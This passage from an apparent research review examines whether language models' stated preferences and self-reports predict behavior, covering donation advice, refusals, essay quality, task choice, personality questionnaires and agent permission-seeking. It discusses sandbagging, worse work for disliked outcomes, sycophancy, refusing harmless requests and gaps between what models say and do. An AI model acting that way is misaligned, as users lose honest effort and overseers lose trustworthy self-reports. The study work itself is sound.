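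The match was weaker for some priorities and games. When models were instructed to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.95 in the allocation tasks and 0.99 in the game about a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Across the sets of instructions, environmental weights from one game generally correlated more strongly with those from another game than the weights from the allocation tasks did. For altruism in Gemma and Qwen, weights from the allocation tasks correlated with those from a game about as strongly as weights from another game did.

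## Stated preferences against work actually done

In the games that Abels and colleagues used, a model acted by naming a number of tokens, but agents mostly do longer work, such as tracking down a fact or writing a report. A preference could influence what a model recommends to a user, which job it chooses, or how well it does a job whose result it likes or dislikes. Several studies from 2026 examine whether preferences affect one or more of these outcomes. None of them measures status quo bias or the endowment effect, but they show how much preferences affect what a model does.

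### From a ranking to advice and performance

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, covers the widest range of outcomes. Five models from two companies judged 72 possible donation recipients. The researchers withhold the recipients' names and call the models A to E.

In one test, each model saw every pair of recipients five times and picked the one with the more positive impact on the world. Slama and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system devised for ranking chess players:

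rating = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins)

Every recipient started with a rating of 1500, so each was expected to win half its comparisons, and the final order ranked recipients by how often they won. In the other test, each model ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list from best to worst. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, so the answers barely depended on how the question was asked.

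Separate conversations then measured behavior. In one test, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. In another, the user asked a yes-or-no question about a passage of text, taken from the reading comprehension benchmark BoolQ, and promised to give the prize money to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. The table shows how strongly each model's stated preferences correlated with its behavior across recipients.

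| Model | Donation advice | Readiness to give advice | Accuracy on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

These are within-model correlations, so they can't show which model would favor its preferred recipients most.

Stated preferences match donation advice nearly perfectly, but the two tests used almost the same question. Someone who asks where to donate probably wants to know which recipient does the most good, which was also the question in the preference test. Both tests also presented recipients in pairs. When models instead divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were lower, at 0.80 to 0.91. The advice is also a one-shot text answer, so this result mostly shows that one questionnaire predicts another. It still matters in practice because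 real users ask for donation advice and may act on it.

Refusals are better evidence because the model wasn't prompted to express a preference by refusing. In the main experiment, Slama and colleagues suppressed refusals by either starting the model's answer for it or telling it to begin with a statement of compliance. They then repeated the donation questions without suppressing refusals, resubmitting each one until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the recipients ranked lower, especially when both recipients in a pair did. For individual pairs, the two ratings and their interaction explained from 5% (Model A) to 31% (Model D) of the variation in attempts.

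Controversy, rather than the ranking itself, may cause the refusals. Developers often train models to stay out of controversies, so a controversial recipient might both rank low and lead to more refusals. The reasons Models C, D and E gave for refusing fit this explanation. They cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 1% to 2% for the most preferred quarter, where they almost always said the decision was a personal one.

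On the reading questions, Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the recipients it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most, despite a correlation of 0.64. Averaging each recipient's accuracy over 9,427 questions removes so much noise that a tiny difference can produce a high correlation. Model B showed a similar effect. Model D tended to be more accurate for recipients it ranked low, though the trend was significant only in a second set of 3,270 questions. It showed this tendency even though its donation advice matched its preferences as closely as any model's.

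The agent tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The agents had a command line, Python and web search. The user told the agents that the organizers of a competition would donate up to $1,000 to a named recipient, depending on the share of tasks solved. Each model attempted 53 easier GAIA tasks and 16 easier Cybench tasks five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred recipients. Slama and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the two groups of recipients for any model on either benchmark.

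Each model completed 2,650 episodes on GAIA and 800 on Cybench, which is a small sample for effects of this size. If agents succeed half the time and the episodes are independent, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. Detecting a difference as small as Model C's on the reading questions would take more than 100,000 episodes per group. The incentive was also weak, because solving one more task would have changed the donation by only a fraction of the $1,000.

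Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to the minimum the providers allowed, because they wanted to measure automatic responses. They could therefore have missed an agent that would try harder after reflecting on who benefits. The Institute's summary of the study points out that they did not directly measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

*Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in an agent task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money. An agent could give up sooner for a recipient it dislikes without lowering its success rate, if it did so only on tasks it would have failed anyway. The GAIA and Cybench results therefore leave open whether preferences affect how long an agent keeps trying.

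### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, selected tasks on which they knew models could do better or worse. They first had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes. These included saving a number of people of a given religion or nationality, saving a number of animals of a given species, and enacting a policy. The researchers then fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of each outcome fluctuates around an average, called its utility. The further apart two utilities are, the more reliably the language model picks the outcome with the higher one.

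The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that were not used to fit them. Some of these choices were easy to predict, because all the models preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. But the utilities also correctly predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which did not involve group sizes.

Each model then entered writing competitions. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The entry was a persuasive essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries for the same assignment, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

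More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the rest (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). The table lists this result alongside Zhou and Ackerman's other comparisons.

| First entry | Second entry | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
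| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prompt urges maximum effort | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The effort comparison is evidence against two other explanations for a result near 50%, that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges could not tell better entries from worse ones. When the prompt ended with a plea for maximum care and effort, the same models wrote better entries for the same kinds of assignment, and judges of the same kind could tell. The improvement was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas preferred outcomes produced no significant improvement in any of them.

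The null result would mean little without this control. In a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers explain that they first tried three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. A strong appeal for effort did not raise scores on any of them, so it would have been uninformative if preferred outcomes had not raised them either. The GAIA and Cybench experiments had no comparable control, so it is unclear whether anything in the prompt could have made those agents more successful.

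The control is limited, though, because an exhortation tells the model what kind of text to produce, while a promised outcome only gives it a reason to produce a good one. The 76.8% shows that better writing was possible and detectable, but not that any reward could have brought it about. The harmful outcomes, such as research on biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups, come closer to testing that, because they appeared in the same place in the prompt as the preferred ones. After Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the remaining entries for these outcomes were worse than those written for no outcome. Models evidently process what the sponsor will fund, at least when developers train them not to support it.

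Win rates can be converted into rough effect sizes by ignoring ties and assuming that the quality of a model's entries is normally distributed across attempts. A win rate of 76.8% then means that exhortation improves the average entry by about 1.04 standard deviations. The upper end of the confidence interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6%, corresponds to about 0.13 standard deviations. The experiment therefore rules out an average effect of preferred outcomes much larger than an eighth of the effect of exhortation.

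This result rules out much less for any single model. Each combination of model and task had only about 138 comparisons with a winner, so after correcting for 28 tests, the preferred side would have needed to win roughly 64% of those comparisons to be significant. An average near 50% could also hide effects in opposite directions, like those of Models C and D on the reading questions.

If the preferred outcomes were too weak as incentives, larger differences in utility should have produced higher win rates. Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend overall. The tenth of comparisons with the largest differences was an exception, at 57.3%. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this came entirely from the policy outcomes, apparently because models wrote worse entries for policies they disliked. Most models ranked a total ban on abortion last or near last among the policies. Models did not write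 better entries for preferred policies than for an unspecified outcome, so a strong dislike may affect the quality of work even when a strong liking doesn't.

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes had changed behavior in the same prompts, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion. The first point is not decisive, because a model may balk at the mention of biological weapons whether or not it believes in the sponsor. The prompts also told models to focus only on the topic and not to mention the competition, which may have encouraged them to ignore the prize. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference on the essays, the only task where Zhou and Ackerman tried it. They did not test the most advanced models or any agent tasks in the main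 experiment.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They also detected no effect on performance. This is weaker evidence than the writing competitions, because the models solved some tasks almost every time and may have lacked the ability to do better on others.

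The reward may need to be part of the task itself. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), agents in four tasks hardly responded when the prompt merely restated their existing goal as an incentive. The study contrasts these verbal incentives with binding ones, such as a penalty that the program subtracts from the agent's payoff in a bargaining game. A donation to save pandas is likewise outside the task of writing an essay on bicycle lanes, because what makes the essay good doesn't depend on the donation.

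### Choosing a task and having to do it

Models may care more about the work than about what someone promises to do afterwards. Wang and colleagues offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start immediately on the one they picked.

They analyzed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every task a score, θ. If task i comes first in the prompt and task j second, the probability of choosing i is

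P(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + α)))

where α measures the model's tendency to choose whatever comes first. A negative α means that it favors the second option. Wang and colleagues multiplied the scores by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale. Without position bias, a task that is 100 points ahead of another wins 64% of the time, and one that is 600 points ahead wins 97%.

The position term, α, is essential because it keeps a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference for particular tasks. On one set of tasks, α for Llama 3.3 70B was 964 Elo points, so the model would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6% of the time. Even with α included, the choices of a model that nearly always picks the first option provide very little information about its preferences.

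To test for aversion to tedious work, Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. A model that picks 20 may dislike sorting or may prefer short answers. The researchers therefore offered the same choice for creative tasks, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors, and compared the two kinds of task at equal output length. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this gap was larger in more capable models (a correlation of 0.83). Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58 and not significant.

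Wang and colleagues find this growth surprising because more capable models write longer texts when free to choose the length, and because developers train reasoning models to produce more text. They don't test whether caution about mistakes explains it. Sorting 40 words offers more chances for error than sorting 20, whereas no metaphor is simply incorrect. A model that avoided tasks with more chances for error would therefore look averse to tedium, and a more capable model might be better at predicting its errors.

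Another experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories. A tenth category held 20 invented questions, designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can choose any topic. The invented questions had the highest Elo rating for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Among the real questions, models preferred explaining concepts and avoided product recommendations and ethical judgments. In a larger set of questions, they also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

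In the last experiment, models chose from pairs of realistic job assignments, which came from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and covered nine sectors of the economy. Professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest. The program stopped each response after 300 tokens (word fragments), but the models did not know this when they chose. They worked on each assignment in a single response without tools, which is less than a full agent episode.

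The models agreed less about jobs than about questions. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for the ten question categories and 0.53 for the nine job sectors. Noise could explain part of the difference. Among models that don't reason before answering, the average position bias was 417 Elo points for jobs and 230 for questions, perhaps because the job descriptions are longer. Each sector also combines very different assignments, so its average score is a poor guide to any one of them. If the disagreement is more than noise, there are more differences between models for a questionnaire to predict in the job choices than in the Quora questions.

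Wang and colleagues show that models choose consistently when their choice determines what they do next. They don't show that a questionnaire predicts those choices, because they measured preference only through the choices themselves. A direct test would be to ask the models the same question in a separate conversation, with no work to follow, and compare the answers.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The ratings were reliable, correlating at 0.88 across two rounds. In separate conversations, the researchers gave a model two tasks and told it to choose one and do it. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.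 When its choice changed, the ratings did not differ significantly.

Ratings therefore predicted choices within each model, although Nahum and colleagues stopped the responses before the work began. The tasks ranged so widely, from explaining code to counting to a billion, that prediction was probably easier than it would be in practice. In a comment on his own post, Ackerman suggests that a model's rating of its motivation may be a prediction of how well it will do. If so, ratings and choices could agree because both reflect ability.

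### Why a preference may not reach the quality of the work

Nahum and colleagues also measured the quality of the work, so their study compares choosing a task with doing it well in the same five models. Adding a promise of $1,000 to a task made the models report more motivation and choose that task more often. But the effects of motivating prompts on quality varied by model and by prompt. Motivation ratings did correlate with quality across tasks, at 0.33 when given before the work and 0.41 when given after it. This may only mean that models give higher ratings to tasks they do well.

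Prompts that described the work as pointless lowered its quality in all the models. One of these prompts included the claim that there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try hard. Framing the money as a loss worked better than framing it as a gain in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Nahum and colleagues compare this to loss aversion. GPT-4o, one of the five models, had a high loss aversion score in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, but nobody has tested whether such scores predict which models respond most to a threatened loss.

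Part of the explanation may be how directly each outcome depends on the preference. Donation advice requires the model to give its view of the recipients, and a choice between tasks requires it to compare them before it can begin. But an essay on bicycle lanes doesn't require an opinion about pandas, so the preference would have to improve hundreds of small decisions about wording and argument to make the essay better.

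A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into the same answer every time, as it could for the decision models in the grocery store. If an equally slight preference improved a model's writing by a tenth of a standard deviation, the entry written for the preferred outcome would win only about 53% of comparisons, which is within Zhou and Ackerman's confidence interval. The preference could therefore be equally weak in both cases but easy to detect only in the advice.

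Training may widen the gap between the preferences models state and the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness suppresses the influence of preferences on performance, because it rewards good work whoever benefits. This pressure is weaker when a user asks for a recommendation or when either of two tasks would be acceptable. Training to avoid harm has the opposite effect, since it teaches models to withhold help. Together, these effects would explain why models refused more often when they disliked the recipient and wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, but did not perform detectably better when the outcome was attractive. Comparing versions of one model with more and less training for helpfulness would test this explanation.

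*Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that misaligned preferences found by paired choices are likely not a safety concern, because they don't motivate behavior. That conclusion is too broad, given the evidence on advice. Someone who asks a model where to donate will probably get a recommendation that reflects the model's own preference, even if that preference has little effect on the essays it writes.

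The results on choice are more relevant to status quo bias and the endowment effect than the results on quality, because both keeping a mug and leaving a preselected product in the basket are choices. The finding that preferences did not improve essays is therefore weak evidence that an agent's trades would be free of these biases. But an agent usually makes such choices in the middle of a task, while serving a user's goal, and the GAIA and Cybench experiments recorded only whether the agent succeeded. An experiment in which the agent researched two recipients and then sent the money itself would test whether a stated preference still determines the choice at the end of a longer task.

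## Personality and attitude questionnaires against behavioral tasks

Researchers have given language models many of the personality and attitude questionnaires that psychologists often use to predict what people will do, and compared the scores with the models' behavior on separate tasks. These studies are the largest group of direct tests of predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts separately measured behavior. None of them covers status quo bias or the endowment effect, and the behavior they measure is usually a text answer with no tool calls.

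### Questionnaires written for people

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires to twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior in pursuit of goals. Each model answered 27 times, under varying standing instructions and levels of randomness, and the scores were fairly stable. They also tested six models before instruction training, which made every score except agreeableness less variable.

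The same models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, implicit bias, sycophancy and two aspects of honesty. The expected direction of each association came from research on people, which has found, for example, that people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, about the rate expected by chance. Only Qwen3-235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, in 82% of its associations.

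A score can predict a model's behavior without predicting it in the same direction as in people. Only about 5% of the tests would be significant if there were no associations, so the scores may contain some information about behavior. But the tests share models and prompts, which can produce extra false positives. To use the information, a developer would also have to find out whether each association is positive or negative in a particular model.

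Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors, and a study with 27 independent observations of one model would detect a correlation of that size only about 17% of the time. Stable scores make detection even harder, because a correlation within one model requires its score to vary. To check whether the remaining variation was reproducible, Kocielnik and colleagues later repeated the Big Five questionnaire under the same settings in a second conversation. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait, so most of the variation within a model was noise and could not have predicted behavior.

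Comparisons between models avoid this problem, because average scores differ from one model to another. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues, models that scored as more sexist or racist tended to behave in less sexist or racist ways. Their tests looked sound by other standards. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, and most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did. Answers were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. A third test measured five moral values, such as care and respect for authority. Its scores had weak positive or negative correlations with the advice that models gave on moral dilemmas.

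Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Consistent with this, they also found that larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

The test also did not match the task closely. The racism test measures opinions about why Black Americans are worse off, while the housing task measures how prosperous the recommended neighborhoods are. A model could reject every racist statement on the test and still associate Black users with poorer neighborhoods because of patterns in its training data.

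### Questions about one intended behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether more specific questions predict behavior better. They based their questions on the theory of planned behavior, which holds that intentions predict behavior most directly. In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

Before a card game, for example, a model rated from 1 to 7 its agreement with statements such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". Other statements were about whether the strategy was good, whether others expected the model to follow it, and whether the model could do so. None of the prompts included an instruction to act in line with those answers.

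Eleven models did four tasks:

- In the card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds. Each card added points, but a loss card wiped out the round's gains and carried a penalty.
- For sycophancy, it judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged each again after the user had given the opposite answer.
- For honesty, it answered 30 factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again when shown its answer.
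- For implicit bias, it assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.

The 54 observations for each model and task came from 27 settings. Each setting appeared once with questions about one strategy and once with questions about another, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The behavioral score measured how closely the model's behavior matched the strategy in the questions.

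When the specific questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average within-model correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. By comparison, no Big Five trait had an average correlation above 0.07 with any task. The correlations for the specific questions varied widely between models, averaging 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The overall average of 0.25 depends on how the tasks are weighted. It includes one kind of rating for implicit bias and two for each of the other three tasks. Weighting all four tasks equally lowers the average to about 0.14.

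The comparison also favors the specific questions because they name a strategy that the model can then adopt, whereas a statement about being talkative does not. Asking about two different strategies also creates variation in ratings and behavior that the trait questionnaire lacks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry but argue that naming the behavior is part of what makes a question specific.

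Results from only 11 models give little basis for using broad traits to choose between models. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks on average, as theory predicts. But only one of the other seven pairings of trait and task showed a significant difference between models, and it was the opposite of what theory predicts.

### What happens in a fresh conversation

A model's questionnaire answers could match its behavior for two reasons. One is common-cause coupling, where something stable in the model shapes both, such as the general reluctance to give things up discussed earlier. The other is context priming, where the questions and answers influence the behavior because they are still in the model's context. For example, a model might say it would keep a mug, then refuse to trade it because of that earlier answer.

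Asking the questions in one conversation and giving the task in another removes priming but leaves any common cause in place. Kocielnik and colleagues did this with the same settings and found very different results for the four tasks:

| Task | Rating used | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude to the strategy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
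| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) still had a clearly positive average across the tasks. The average over all 11 models was about 0.05. Qwen3-235B, the one exception in Han and colleagues' study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Han and colleagues had also separated questionnaires from tasks, so the exception they found did not carry over to these more specific questions.

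The behavior itself shows how strong priming can be:

| Questions earlier in the conversation | Cards turned over per round | Answers changed to agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| About avoiding losses, or about independent judgment | 8.1 | 0% |
| About seeking gains, or about deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |
| Big Five personality | 13.2 | 17% |
| None | 8.9 | 55% |

Models took more than twice as much risk after rating statements about seeking gains as after rating statements about avoiding losses. They also deferred to the user much less after the personality questionnaire than after no questionnaire, even though that questionnaire mentions neither cards nor moral dilemmas. A safety test that puts its questions and tasks in one conversation could therefore badly underestimate how sycophantic a model is in ordinary use.

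The correlation for implicit bias hardly changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the correlation persists after separation when something outside the conversation anchors the behavior. To support this, they compared how much the two sets of questions changed ratings and behavior. In sycophancy and the card game, behavior changed more than ratings did, and the correlations nearly vanished after separation. In honesty and implicit bias, ratings changed more, and the correlations stayed large. But with only four tasks, ranking them by relative change and by remaining correlation would give the same order by chance one time in 24.

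The scoring also makes the correlations from separate conversations hard to interpret. In a fresh conversation, behavior can't depend on which strategy the questions described, so the researchers compared the same behavior with both strategies. The correlation therefore mostly shows whether a model gives a higher rating to the strategy that its usual behavior resembles. It is not evidence that ratings and behavior rise and fall together as conditions change. Even in the same conversation, the card game was the only task where they clearly did so within a single strategy.

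The apparent success on honesty has further problems. In separate conversations, three models had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven had 0.15 or less. The two strategies were reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, which are not opposites and need different measures of behavior. A model could get a high correlation by rating one strategy higher and happening to score better on that strategy's measure. Kocielnik and colleagues themselves treat honesty as a provisional case of common-cause coupling.

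### Personas change the answers more than the behavior

A persona might give a model a more consistent identity across conversations than settings such as randomness do. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas generally made self-reports more consistent across conversations. But nine models had shown no clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations, and none of them gained one with personas. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

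Han and colleagues gave models personas that each targeted a particular trait. An agreeable persona strongly raised agreeableness scores but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A persona high in self-regulation raised self-regulation scores but did not reliably change risk-taking.

This seems to conflict with the trading experiment, in which loss-averse personas affected when agents switched styles. But that persona described the relevant act, whereas "agreeable" does not specify whether a model should abandon its moral judgment when a user disagrees. Specific wording may therefore matter for instructions as well as questions.

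### Counting a negative correlation as a success

Kocielnik and colleagues report that 41 of 77 correlations in the same conversation were significant and in the direction theory predicts. The 41 include eight negative correlations on implicit bias, which they count as agreement because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. On the other three tasks, 33 of the 64 reported correlations were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative.

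The human evidence doesn't clearly predict a negative correlation. In people, stated attitudes and implicit bias usually have a weak positive correlation, of about 0.15 to 0.25, and only occasionally a negative one. Kocielnik and colleagues also describe the task as a control, on which questions about intentions shouldn't predict behavior in the usual way because implicit bias isn't deliberate. The prediction is therefore a weak test, because it can accommodate any result. A positive correlation would have matched the usual human finding, one near zero would have suited a control, and a negative one matches the idea of suppression.

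The scoring method could explain the negative correlation more simply. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 6 and its intention to sort them quickly and intuitively at 4. If its sorting is equally stereotyped in both cases, it is scored as a poor match for the first intention and a good match for the second. The higher rating then goes with the poorer match, which makes the correlation strongly negative even though the model's behavior did not change.

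The data fit this account. The observations on implicit bias form two clusters, one for each strategy. When Kocielnik and colleagues instead compared changes in ratings with changes in the bias score, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16). Models that stated stronger intentions were no more biased on average than other models.

The result therefore shows that models endorsed an unbiased strategy that did not describe their behavior, not that intending to be unbiased makes a model more biased. The questionnaire still failed as a predictor of behavior, because anyone who took a high rating at face value would have wrongly expected little bias.

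### Scenarios built from the questions

Loose matching is less likely to explain a gap between questionnaire answers and behavior when researchers build the behavioral test from the questionnaire itself. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They first turned each questionnaire statement into a claim about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people do so.

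A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each of 155 statements. In each scenario, a user asks for help choosing between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers discarded the 8% that any of the three rejected. When the researchers deliberately paired scenarios with the wrong statements, the rejection rate rose to 87%, so the reviewers were evidently checking whether each scenario matched its statement.

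In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a trip to Iceland at a sale price but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait. When people agree this strongly, a model that gives different advice may just be missing the sensible answer, so Taubenfeld and colleagues compared advice with self-reports only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed.

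All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The models' ranking by self-report also often differed from their ranking by advice.

The first result is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it looks, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale does not correspond to recommending an action half the time. A model could recommend thinking before acting in most situations and still favor the quick option in 55% of these scenarios, which make both actions attractive. The mismatch in rankings is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies.

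Still, the models may have differed too little for their rankings to mean much. Even when people were evenly divided, an average of at least 83% of answers from ten models favored the same action. The advice was also about what a user should do, so it doesn't show how impulsively a model would act as an agent.

### Questions about traits that models have

Human traits may be the wrong ones to ask language models about. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 questions about behaviors on which models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras asked each of 25 models every question 30 times.

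Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers vary together, reduced 240 of these questions to 100 that measure five traits: responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Scores on all five were highly reliable, and no trait closely matched any of the Big Five.

To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the responses on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

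| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average between-model correlation for self-reports was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain such a low average, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

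The models' self-descriptions failed most tellingly on guardedness. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, and it was the trait on which their ratings agreed best with those of the judge models. Raters could therefore see the differences in caution, but the self-descriptions did not reflect them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

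Only self-reported verbosity came close to matching behavior, and its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. It correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a response, but at 0.35 with how often a model offered further help, so it may reflect a tendency to add things the user did not request.

Using language models to judge whether such a questionnaire works is also risky. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), though Contreras did not correct for multiple tests. Based on the models' ratings alone, the questionnaire would have seemed to predict responsiveness fairly well.

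Neither borrowed human traits nor loose matching between questionnaire and task seems to be the only problem, because fixing one without the other wasn't enough. Contreras used traits suited to models but asked about general tendencies, with only four prompts for each trait. Taubenfeld and colleagues used scenarios that matched the task more closely but kept the human traits. A questionnaire might need both traits suited to models and a close match to the task.

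The rating format may also be a problem. Contreras also wrote short scenarios for the same behaviors, each with four possible responses. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the rated statements (an average correlation of −0.07). GPT-4o's scores for status quo bias conflicted in a similar way.

### Writing a questionnaire about bias

A broad trait statement about the endowment effect would be "I find it hard to part with my possessions". A more specific questionnaire would describe the agent's task, such as filling a customer's box from an inventory, and have the model rate statements like "I will swap an item I hold for one that suits the customer equally well". It should also include a statement about keeping the item, to check whether the model agrees with everything.

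There is still little evidence that specific questions predict models' behavior. Most of their advantage over trait questions appeared when they were asked in the same conversation as the task. But answers to specific questions at least give predictions that researchers can check with the exchange test. Researchers should compare ratings with the exchange effect rather than with how well the agent matched a named strategy, because a matching score can correlate strongly with the ratings even if the agent's behavior never changes.

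The aim is to predict what the agent does in a fresh context, with no trace of the questionnaire in its conversation, notes or stored memories. To measure priming separately, the researcher could run the same exchange test in three groups of episodes: one after questions about swaps, one after unrelated questions of similar length, and one with no questions. A difference between the unrelated-questions and no-questions groups would show that answering any questionnaire changes how the agent trades. A difference between the swap-questions and unrelated-questions groups would show the effect of asking about swaps.

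Priming could also be used to reduce bias. After rating statements about independent judgment, the models almost never changed a moral answer to agree with the user. A developer might similarly reduce an agent's bias by asking about its trading policy at the start of each episode, even if the answers didn't predict what it would do without the question. In the card game, however, questions about seeking gains made models take far more risks. Asking an agent whether it intends to hold on to what it has could likewise create the bias that the developer wants to measure.

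## What models say and what their tool calls do

In most of the personality studies, the behavior measured was itself a text answer, and the questions often matched the tasks poorly. A more direct test compares what a model writes with the tool calls the same model sends in the same situation. Researchers have done this for permissions, safety rules and simple games, but not for status quo bias or the endowment effect.

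### The same decision, judged and carried out

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one scenario, the user asks the model to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In the text version, the model saw a proposed tool call, such as permanently deleting a thumbnail, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the agent version, it received the same task with 15 simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any time.

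All ten models asked the user less often when acting as agents than they chose asking when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose asking in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its episodes.

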